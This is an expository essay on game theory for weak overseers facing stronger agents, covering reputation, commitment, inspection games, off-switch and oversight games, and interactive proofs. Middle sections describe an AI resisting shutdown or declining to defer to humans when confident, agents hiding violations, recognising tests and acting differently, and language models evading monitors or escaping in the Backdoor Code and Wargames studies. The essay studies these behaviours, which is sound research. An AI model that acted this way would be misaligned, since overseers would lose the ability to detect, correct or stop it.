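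Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that such a small doubt is enough if the leader is patient. An opponent resists only if it gives Tough a probability of one half or less. If the leader then plays Tough anyway, the probability that it is the committed type at least doubles. Starting from 1/1000, this can happen at most nine times, because after nine doublings the probability is above one half and every later opponent yields. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sketches the general proof, which similarly shows that an ordinary player who imitates the committed type faces only a limited number of rounds in which the opponent doesn't make its best reply.

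So the leader gets 3 in at most nine rounds and 5 in all the others. If each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, this is worth at least 4.83 per round. With a factor of 0.9, the guarantee is only 3.77, less than the 4 that the leader could get by playing Mild. The leader can secure this bound by repeating one action, and it holds in every equilibrium, which is a much stronger result than the existence of one good equilibrium.

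The argument relies on opponents who care only about the present round. A single opponent who stays for the whole game may expect Tough and resist anyway, hoping the leader will eventually give in or fearing that yielding will lead to worse terms later. It may also never learn about a punishment it doesn't trigger. The five-state machine defects for three rounds after a defection, but an opponent who always cooperates never sees this, even if it predicts every action the machine takes. A reputation can still work against a long-lived opponent in some games. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* gives the example of two-sided bargaining in which only one bargainer might be tough. That bargainer does as well as if it were known for certain to be tough.

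Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that no player can keep up a false reputation forever if others see its actions imperfectly. Once opponents are almost convinced that the leader always plays Tough, they dismiss a "mild" signal as an error. An uncommitted leader can then occasionally play Mild, earning 6 points instead of 5, with little risk. But "mild" signals then appear slightly more often than errors alone would produce, and opponents who keep records eventually notice. With perfect observation, the first Mild would have exposed the leader, so it would have had no reason to play Mild.

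This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's bound, which concerns the value of the whole game at the start, when payoffs in the distant future count for little. Mailath and Samuelson (2015), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe the bound as irrelevant in the long run when monitoring is imperfect. A leader that really is committed doesn't have this problem, since its record keeps matching what opponents expect.

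An imitator does even worse against opponents with short memories. In *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, each new opponent samples past rounds at random and is less likely to find older ones. If the chance of finding a round falls with age faster than a fairly lax threshold, the long-lived player stops investing in a reputation and plays every round for its immediate payoff.

### Rules of thumb

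A player can also commit itself by failing to make distinctions. Heller and Winter (2013), in *Rule Rationality*, study players who apply one rule to several different games, when opponents can observe which games they lump together. Suppose two players face one of these games, each with a probability of one half:

| | Both cooperate | One defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
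| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 9, 9 | 9.5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 9, 9 | 8.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Players who choose separately in each game defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so they average at most 5. A player who can't or won't tell the games apart must act the same way in both. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 9 and defecting gives an average of (9.5 + 8.5)/2, also 9, so this player has no reason to defect. Two such players can cooperate in both games and get 9 if each can see that the other uses the same coarse rule, and both would defect on seeing a rule that distinguishes the games.

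In a second example, a chain store faces one potential competitor after another. If a competitor enters, both sides get 0 if the store fights and 2 if it accommodates. If the competitor stays out, the store gets 5. A store that knows which competitor is the last won't fight that one, and by the same backward reasoning as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, it won't fight any of them, so every competitor enters. A store whose rule ignores how many competitors remain can fight every entrant, as long as more competitors are likely to come, and competitors who know the rule stay out.

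An inability to see exceptions can therefore help a weaker player, but only if the opponent can see the inability and it is hard or impossible to repair. Even then, it doesn't help in every game. Heller and Winter prove that coarse rules leave both players' average payoffs unchanged if every game is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total. Any equilibrium in which a player departs from its best reply also no longer holds if there is a small chance that the opponent will overlook a change of rule.

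### Programs that read each other

Computer programs could make commitments much easier to see. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can inspect the other's program before it acts. Ao and Wu (2026) explain in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that such programs can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

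A weaker player can enforce cooperation by incentive if it first publishes a very short program that plays C when the other program's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. With the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a stronger opponent then gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Comparing two texts takes almost no computing power. The weaker player could also demand more, with a program that plays C 40% of the time against the one-line program "play C" and always plays D against any other. An opponent that submits "play C" then gets 1.2, and the weaker player gets 3.6.

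The stronger player could publish the same demand first. If neither player has published yet, Tennenholtz's result implies that the range of possible outcomes is as wide as in the repeated game.

Comparing texts is also fragile, since an extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld suggests a program that plays C with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first in turn, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain. The chain ends after about 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate. Against a program that always plays D, this one plays C only 5% of the time. Ao and Wu cite a 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues that develops more robust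 versions of the simulation approach.

Simulation requires a player to run its opponent's program, which a weaker player may not be able to do. It can get around this by defecting unless the opponent plays through a program small enough to check. It still has to know that the program it checked is the one that will act. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents. It requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

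### When only one side is readable

In chicken, a driver whose program is to go straight gains if the opponent can read that program, even if the opponent's own program is hidden. In matching pennies, a player whose program the opponent can read loses every round. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, being readable in this way achieves nothing. A player who can't read the opponent's program can't make cooperation depend on it, so the opponent defects.

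Ao and Wu study people who choose between an AI agent that always cooperates, which they call "moral AI", and one that leaves them free to defect. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation but defect if they expect the other side to. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a conditional cooperator gets 3 extra points of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, conditional cooperators must make up at least half the population to cooperate without AI. If everyone can see which AI the other side uses, then once conditional cooperators exceed one sixth of the population, some of them adopt the moral AI and cooperation begins.

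A commitment is less useful when others see it only some of the time. If each person sees the other's AI in half of all encounters, conditional cooperators must make up more than a third of the population before anyone adopts the moral AI. By contrast, a visible restriction that fails 10% of the time lowers the threshold slightly, from 16.7% to 15.5%, because others still respond to the restriction and its user occasionally gets a chance to defect.

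However, selfish people never adopt the moral AI in this model. They can see who has adopted it, and they get 5 points from each encounter with a user, who gets 0. Selfish people become more common, and eventually nobody uses the moral AI. Letting people refuse encounters can prevent this. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't, though other equilibria still favour selfish people. Committing to unconditional cooperation is therefore a poor choice unless the user can refuse to deal with exploiters.

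A player can also suffer from being able to reveal too much. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which. The defender's payoff comes first:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
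| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the defender is chooses a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose the defender has an AI adviser that can prove the defender's strength to everyone and always acts in the defender's interest. When the defender is strong, the adviser reveals it and there is no attack. But an attacker who hears nothing now concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, so its average falls from 2 to (3 − 10)/2, or −3.5. If the adviser had committed beforehand to stay silent in both cases, the defender would still have got 2.

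Private advice can hurt as well. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender who can't tell which of two states holds does best to decline a risky guess. The attacker's best reply also suits the defender, who gets a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an adviser will tell the defender the right answer, the defender's payoff falls to 2. A weaker player can therefore lose the protection of its visible ignorance when it gains access to a more capable adviser.

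### An opponent that commits first or refuses to yield

Schelling's argument applies equally to the stronger side. The seller of the house could have bet beforehand that he wouldn't accept less than $19,000, and a faster or better-informed player will often act first. Such a player might also adopt a policy of never giving in to commitments that others make to exploit it.

"Agent simulates predictor", a problem that Gary Drescher proposed in 2010 and Vladimir Slepnev published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2011, shows why a capable player might want such a policy. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The predictor is weaker than the agent, which can simulate it in full. It can't simulate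 the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.

The agent therefore works out what is in the closed box, treats this as settled, and takes both boxes because that is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this without any simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. Drescher points out that the agent would do better with a way of deciding that the predictor could recognise as leaving the $1,000 behind. The agent loses because it adapts to whatever it learns about the other side, and Gilboa and Samet's unlimited opponent is open to blackmail for much the same reason.

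One remedy is to choose a policy before learning too much. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes an agent that picks its policy after a small amount of computation, then uses its full computing power to carry it out. Before it simulates the predictor, such an agent could decide to leave the $1,000 behind. It could also decide not to swerve for a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel.

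But if committing early is an advantage, both sides want to commit even earlier, a problem Daniel Kokotajlo describes in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that care only about consequences have reason to threaten anyone who might give in, and to give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the other has done, which means before it has thought carefully. Their commitments can then conflict, as when two drivers heading toward each other both commit to going straight without looking, and crash.

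In a reply to Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two people must agree how to divide $10, and one demands $6 while the other considers $5 fair. The second person can accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to it gains nothing, however early the first person does so. This works well if both have the same idea of fairness. If the first person sincerely believes that $6 is fair and sticks to it, the two fail to agree about one time in six and lose about a sixth of the money on average.

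The five-state machine is vulnerable to this policy. It gives its owner 3.5 points per round and an obedient opponent 1.5. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. Suppose the opponent considers 3 each fair. It can obey in just under 80% of games and defect throughout the rest, which brings the owner's average just below 3 and lowers the opponent's own average by only about 0.1. The owner would then do better to offer mutual cooperation.

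However, the policy deters only an owner who can foresee it. A weaker player that can't predict its opponent's response, or that has inherited a machine it can't change, will keep using the machine, and the opponent will gain nothing by giving up its 0.1. An opponent that can recognise such players does best to obey them and refuse only those the policy would deter. This gives a shrewd owner a reason to appear simple-minded, and the opponent a reason to find out how the owner came to choose the machine.

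## Random inspections by a weak overseer

A weaker player (the overseer) that can't watch everything its stronger opponent (the agent) does may still keep it honest by checking a random part of its work and punishing the violations it finds. Tax auditors and ticket inspectors work this way. The theory grew out of studies of arms control in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection Games* (1995). They treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing, so an inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation even in the work it checks.

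### How often the overseer has to look

Suppose the agent gains G from a violation that goes undetected and loses L if the overseer detects it. Complying pays 0. The overseer inspects each action with probability q, and inspecting a violation reveals it with probability d, so the overall chance of detection is qd. A violation then pays (1 − qd)G − qdL on average, which is negative when

qd > G/(G + L).

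With G = 1 and L = 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 10% to deter violations. If d is 0.5, the overseer must inspect more than 20% of actions. If d is 0.08, no inspection rate is enough, because the opponent still gains 0.2 per violation on average even when the overseer inspects every action.

A second look at each action would raise the chance of detection from 8% to about 15% if the two looks fail independently. But an overseer that misses a violation because it doesn't understand what it sees will probably miss it again.

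False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish an agent that complies. If 10% of inspections of honest actions produce a false alarm, the required inspection rate at d = 0.5 rises from 20% to about 24%. With 40% false alarms, the required rate is 71%, and with 45%, no rate works. So an overseer gains little by becoming more suspicious of everything.

### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

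An overseer also has to want to inspect. Say that each inspection costs it 1, an undetected violation costs it 10, and d is 0.5. The average payoffs for each action, with the overseer's first, are:

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −4 |
| **Overseer doesn't inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

If the agent always complies, the overseer does better by not inspecting. If the overseer never inspects, the agent violates. In the only equilibrium, the overseer inspects 20% of the time and the agent violates 20% of the time, and the overseer loses 2 per action on average. Raising the penalty L from 9 to 99 reduces inspections to 2% of the time, but the agent still violates 20% of the time, because at that rate the overseer does equally well whether or not it inspects.

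Now suppose the overseer announces that it will inspect 21% of actions and binds itself to do so. The agent would lose 0.05 on average from each violation, so it always complies, and the overseer spends only 0.21 per action. Raising the inspection rate by one percentage point has eliminated the violations. The overseer needs to be bound because every inspection wastes money once the agent complies, and an agent that expects the overseer to start skipping inspections will go back to violating.

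This advantage of announcing first goes back to *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966). Maschler assumes that the inspector may announce a mixed strategy, while the other player, who has already promised to comply, can't openly threaten to break that promise. The assumption matters because if the agent could bind itself first to violating 19% of the time, the overseer's best reply would be never to inspect. The agent would then get 0.19 per action and the overseer would lose 1.9.

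*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends inspector leadership to inspections that can raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies.

The overseer wants the agent to know the inspection rate but not which actions it will inspect. An agent that believes the rate is 5% will violate even if the true rate is 21%. An agent that knows which actions the overseer will inspect will comply on that 21% and violate on the rest. Partial leaks also weaken deterrence. An agent that learns that the overseer never inspects at weekends will violate then, however high the average rate is.

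An overseer with a fixed number of inspections reveals information each time it uses one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a model in which the agent sees each inspection and can count how many are left. Suppose the game lasts ten days, the agent intends one violation, G and L are the same as before, and inspections never miss. By von Stengel's formula, the agent's expected gain is 0.47 if the overseer has one inspection, 0.17 with two, and 0.04 with three. Two inspections in ten days is double the 10% rate that would deter the agent if the overseer decided at random each day, independently of other days. It fails to deter the agent here because the agent can wait until both inspections have been used and then violate safely.

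The overseer's best schedule therefore saves inspections for later. With two available, it inspects on the first day with probability 1/12 and has a 5/6 chance of still being able to inspect on the last day. If the overseer commits to this schedule, the agent complies as long as any inspections remain. The schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the agent plans or has already got away with, so the overseer doesn't need to know about the ones it missed.

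### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent can make a violation look more like ordinary work, which lowers d. It may also be able to do more with a successful violation, which raises G. If G rises from 1 to 9 while L stays at 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%, so an overseer with d = 0.5 can't deter the agent even by inspecting everything.

The overseer must still be able to apply the penalty L after a violation, and the agent must want to avoid it. Losing its licence costs a firm money. For an AI system, the penalty might be shutdown or retraining, which is a loss only if the system has aims that these would set back. If L is 0, the agent never does worse by violating than by complying. If a violation would let the agent escape the penalty, detecting it afterwards doesn't help.

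### AI systems that share the overseer's payoff

Several formal models of AI oversight avoid the problem of penalties by giving the AI system the same payoff as the human. In one of them, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has a plan worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

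Suppose U is 10 with 80% probability and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 on average and waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the plan when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 10e, so the robot waits only if e is below 20%, the chance that its own plan is bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan waits only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, and one that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model errors as more common when less is at stake, which gives a similar trade-off.

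Later work on human irrationality supports this. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to allow shutdown if it is too certain about what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a boundedly rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. So a robot that learns more about what people want may defer to them less, even though it shares their goals.

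A perfectly rational human can also lose the robot's deference by knowing too little. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, the AI knows which version its code works on, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives both of them these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

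| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan averages 1.75. In that plan, the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and asks only about code for version 2.0, which could crash the computer.

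Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human observes everything useful that the AI does. The AI never needs to defer if it observes everything useful that the human does. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make always deferring worse. If the human in the example didn't know the version either, approving everything would be optimal, and the AI would lose nothing by always asking. Once the human learns the version, always asking loses 0.75 on average. The model assumes that asking has no penalty and that both sides want the same thing.

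*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds repeated decisions and a payoff penalty for using attention. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the AI or shut it down only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't hurt the human. It requires two assumptions:

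- One shared function must track both players' incentives, rising by exactly as much as a player gains when that player changes its own policy. Games with this property are called Markov potential games.
- Apart from its effect on that function, being asked more often must not benefit the human.

Both conditions hold if the players have identical rewards, but then the theorem shows only that whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati prove that, if the identical rewards penalise both unsafe actions and oversight, and safe policies exist, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight. A third theorem bounds the loss in task performance if each correction is only slightly worse than what the AI would have done.

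The guarantee weakens if each player also has a private reward of up to κ per step. When the AI gains by acting alone, the human can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that is 40 points. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, the penalty for stepping into lava is 50, so small differences in interests at each step could add up to a loss almost that large.

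In that simulation, an AI whose usual route crossed lava learned to ask the human when near it, and violations fell to zero. The simulated human knew only how to pick a random safe move. In a second test, on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, the AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Both the "human" and the AI were language models trained on the same reward, so the test shows that such models can learn to coordinate, but it is little evidence of how an AI with other goals would behave.

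An AI that expects the human to ignore its warning may not ask, even if the two have identical rewards. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the same four choices but gives each side private knowledge. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to collapse. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects a gain of 49. She would step in only if she thought the chance was above 34%. Suppose the robot knows that the bracket is failing. If the operator doesn't treat a question from the robot as evidence of danger, she will let it continue even if it asks. The robot foresees this,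 and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack probably falls.

If both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, the operator will stop it whenever it asks. The robot can't be sure she would mind the outcome, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would is above about 12%. If that chance is 50%, this understanding raises their average payoff by 96. Without that understanding, the operator can still learn from accidents, or from the robot's repeated questions if she takes them into account in later rounds.

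Like the other models, this one relies on a shared payoff. An agent that gains from a violation could choose to play, and the overseer could not stop it. The overseer would need inspections that don't depend on the agent's consent, and would need to know how often they detect anything.

### Measuring oversight across a gap in skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how often a weaker language model can stop a stronger one. One model played the "Guard" and another the "Houdini", which tries to get past it, in four games:

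- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a hidden killer (the Houdini) before it eliminates too many of them.
- In Debate, the Guard judges two Houdinis arguing for opposite answers, a setting with its own theory.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful change in a program and the Guard reviews the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

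Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on its results against the others. A player 400 Elo points behind wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking they used as a rough measure of general ability.

They expected a model's skill at a game to rise with its general ability, but to stay flat among models too weak to play and among those that already play perfectly. They tested this on a counting game in which each player adds 1 to 4 to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always moves to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose, so more intelligence doesn't help beyond that point, as in tic-tac-toe.

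The effect of capability on each role varied a lot between the oversight games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but barely better Houdinis. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, especially as Guards. In Backdoor Code, they improved more as Houdinis.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final target is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and skill in the game rises one for one with general ability. If Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time. If neither role has an advantage, the figures are 9% and 6%. Intermediate overseers therefore help only when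 the Guard's advantage in the game is large enough.

With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They fall further as the target gets stronger. If these rates were values of d, with G = 1 and L = 9 as before, an overseer at the Mafia rate would have to inspect more than 74% of actions to deter violations. Even if the overseer inspected everything, an agent would be indifferent between complying and violating at the Backdoor Code rate, and would violate at the Wargames rate. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. If a judge with that rate also condemned honest agents 48.3% of the time, no inspection rate would deter violations.

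However, there are good reasons not to read these figures as d. The models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points (1103 to 1377), so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, and they assume that skill never plateaus. In Backdoor Code, the Guard also wins whenever the Houdini fails to produce a working backdoor, even if the Guard would have missed one. More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. This detection result is the study's most direct evidence about d, and it is mildly encouraging, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to humans.

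Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, so these lines don't give a value of d for systems released in 2026. The overseer may also have improved if it is a model, but probably not if it is a person. The large differences between the four games also suggest that d has to be measured separately for each kind of violation.

An overseer could estimate d, the chance that inspecting a violation reveals it, by planting violations and counting how many its inspections find. This estimate would probably be too high, because a stronger agent may hide violations in ways that the people planting them didn't think of, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose an overseer measures d as 0.5 when its true value against the agent is 0.08. It will inspect 21% of actions and expect the agent to comply, but it will detect fewer than 2% of violations,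 about a sixth of the share needed to deter the agent.

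## Interactive proofs: a limited verifier and an unlimited prover

The overseer in the last example had to estimate its chance of detecting a violation, and its estimate was far too high. For some claims, a weaker player can calculate a minimum chance of detection that holds against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. It does this with an interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar one the same year.

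The verifier asks questions, called challenges, that depend on random numbers, and accepts or rejects by a fixed rule. *iSMC* (2026), which builds such proofs into a program that checks system designs for errors, defines the two properties the rule needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. Soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a false one, except with a small probability.

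Soundness is a strict guarantee, so interactive proofs are the clearest case of a weak party holding an unlimited one to the truth. Completeness needs the prover's cooperation, because the verifier can't force anyone to prove anything. But a prover that wants the verifier to accept has a good chance only if its claim is true.

### A coin that the prover can't see

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. Showing that they aren't is harder, because with 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ relabellings and none of them may work. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to do it with a coin:

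1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, an unlimited prover can always tell which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is wrong half the time. A lying prover therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds.

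The verifier uses a new coin toss and a new shuffle in each round, so each round is an independent check, unlike an overseer's second look at the same work. The verifier never needs to know how to tell the graphs apart. But the prover must not learn the result of the toss, or it could pass every round with any pair of graphs. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) includes this condition in its formal model. The verifier keeps a private register, and the two sides start from independently prepared states. The prover may otherwise follow any strategy.

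### Catching a false sum

The sum-check protocol, by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. It works even if the verifier announces each random number immediately after drawing it.

Take g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy, with arithmetic modulo 13, so that only the remainder after dividing by 13 counts. The four values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 4, and they sum to 6. Suppose the prover claims the sum is 7.

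1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The truth is 4x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5, which add up to 6 and would expose the lie at once. So the prover sends 5x + 1, whose values are 1 and 6.
2. The verifier confirms that 1 + 6 = 7, draws a random number from 0 to 12, and sends it to the prover. Say it draws 2. The prover's polynomial equals 11 there, so the prover is now claiming that g(2, 0) + g(2, 1) = 11. The true sum is 9.
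3. The verifier asks for g(2, y) as a polynomial in y. The truth is 5y + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover needs 11, so it sends 7y + 2, whose values are 2 and 9.
4. The verifier confirms that 2 + 9 = 11 and draws another random number, say 5. It now works out g(2, 5) itself and gets 27, which is 1 modulo 13. The prover's polynomial gives 37, which is 11. The verifier rejects the claim.

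The false total forced the prover to send a false polynomial, which left it with another false total to defend. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which each round leaves a smaller sum-check with an incorrect claimed sum. The verifier itself computes g only once, at the end, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls this final check the most crucial part of the protocol.

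The prover can escape only if a random number happens to fall where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. The difference between 5x + 1 and 4x + 1 is x, which is 0 only at x = 0. If the verifier had drawn 0 in step 2, the prover's polynomial would have given the correct value, and the prover could have told the truth from then on. In general, the difference between two distinct polynomials of this kind has the form ax + b. Because 13 is a prime number, this expression is 0 for exactly one value of x if a isn't 0, and for none if a is 0. So the prover has at most a 1/13 chance of escaping in each round and at most a 2/13 chance overall, or about 15.4%. (The exact maximum is 25/169, or 14.8%, because the prover only needs luck in the second round if it had none in the first.)

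The verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise, the prover could send a higher-degree polynomial that passes the test at 0 and 1 but agrees with the true one at 12 of the 13 numbers. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound as the number of variables times the degree, divided by the number of values the verifier can draw from. If the degree means the highest total power in any term, it is 2 because of the 2xy term, and the bound is 4/13. If it means the highest power of any single variable, it is 1, and the bound tightens to 2/13.

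The verifier could easily add the four terms in this example itself. With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰, but the verifier still only has to check 100 short polynomials and compute g once. It can also make the chance that a false claim escapes detection negligible by replacing 13 with a much larger prime. With 2¹²⁷ − 1, which has 39 digits, that chance is at most about 6 in 10³⁷ when g has degree 1 in each of the 100 variables. Computers can easily do arithmetic with 39-digit numbers, so using the larger prime adds little work.

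### What a weak verifier can check

Many questions reduce to sums of this kind. A verifier can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by writing "A and B" as A × B and "not A" as 1 − A. Summing the polynomial over all inputs of 0 and 1 then counts the inputs that make the formula true, so an unlimited prover can prove, for example, that no input does.

Adi Shamir took this further with the theorem IP = PSPACE, which he published in full in 1992. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a single prover's answers, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One such problem is to decide who wins from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. An unlimited player could therefore convince a beginner that a position on a large board is won, even though the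 beginner couldn't examine every continuation in a lifetime and wouldn't learn from the proof how to win.

The theorem also shows that no single prover can convince such a verifier of anything outside PSPACE. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check more. It asks one prover a series of questions, then repeats one of those questions, chosen at random, to the other, much as a detective questions two suspects in separate rooms. The provers may agree on their story beforehand, but neither can adjust its answers to what the other has been asked. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that this method extends what the verifier can check to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Computer scientists believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE. If the provers could communicate, they could act as one, and the verifier would again be limited to PSPACE.

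### Paying for a correct answer

In 2012 Pablo Azar and Micali proposed rational proofs, in which the verifier pays the prover for its answer and never rejects it. The payment rule makes the correct answer earn the most on average.

Suppose the verifier wants to know what share of the possible inputs makes a formula true. The prover reports a share. The verifier then tries one random input, records 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, and pays the prover $1 minus the square of the difference between the result and the report. If the true share is 0.75, an honest report earns about 81 cents on average, while reporting 0.5 or 1 earns 75 cents. So a prover who wants to earn the most on average will report the true share, and the verifier only has to test one input.

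This payment rule is a version of Brier's scoring rule, which was designed for weather forecasts and similar predictions. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) uses the same rule to pay several provers. In the model in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018), the verifier talks to each prover in private, and the provers cooperate to maximise their total payment. Cooperating provers can therefore still be useful to the verifier, as long as they earn the most in total by telling the truth.

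Rational proofs enforce honesty through incentives, but small errors may barely reduce the payment. With 100 variables, a report that is off by a single input loses the prover about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ dollars, so a prover will send an estimate if exact counting takes any effort. (The "utility gap" in the 2018 title is the amount a wrong answer loses.) A prover will also lie if lying earns more elsewhere than it loses in payment. In sum-check, by contrast, a prover who would gain a million dollars from the false total still has at most a 2/13 chance of getting it accepted.

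### How the verifier can lose its protection

Sum-check works only if the prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers. If the prover had known in step 1 that the verifier would draw 2, it would have sent 8x + 6. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 1, which add up to the claimed 7, and its value at 2 is the correct 9, so later checks would not have exposed the false claim. The prover can cheat in the same way if the verifier announces its number before receiving the polynomial, so the order of the messages matters as much as the quality of the random numbers.

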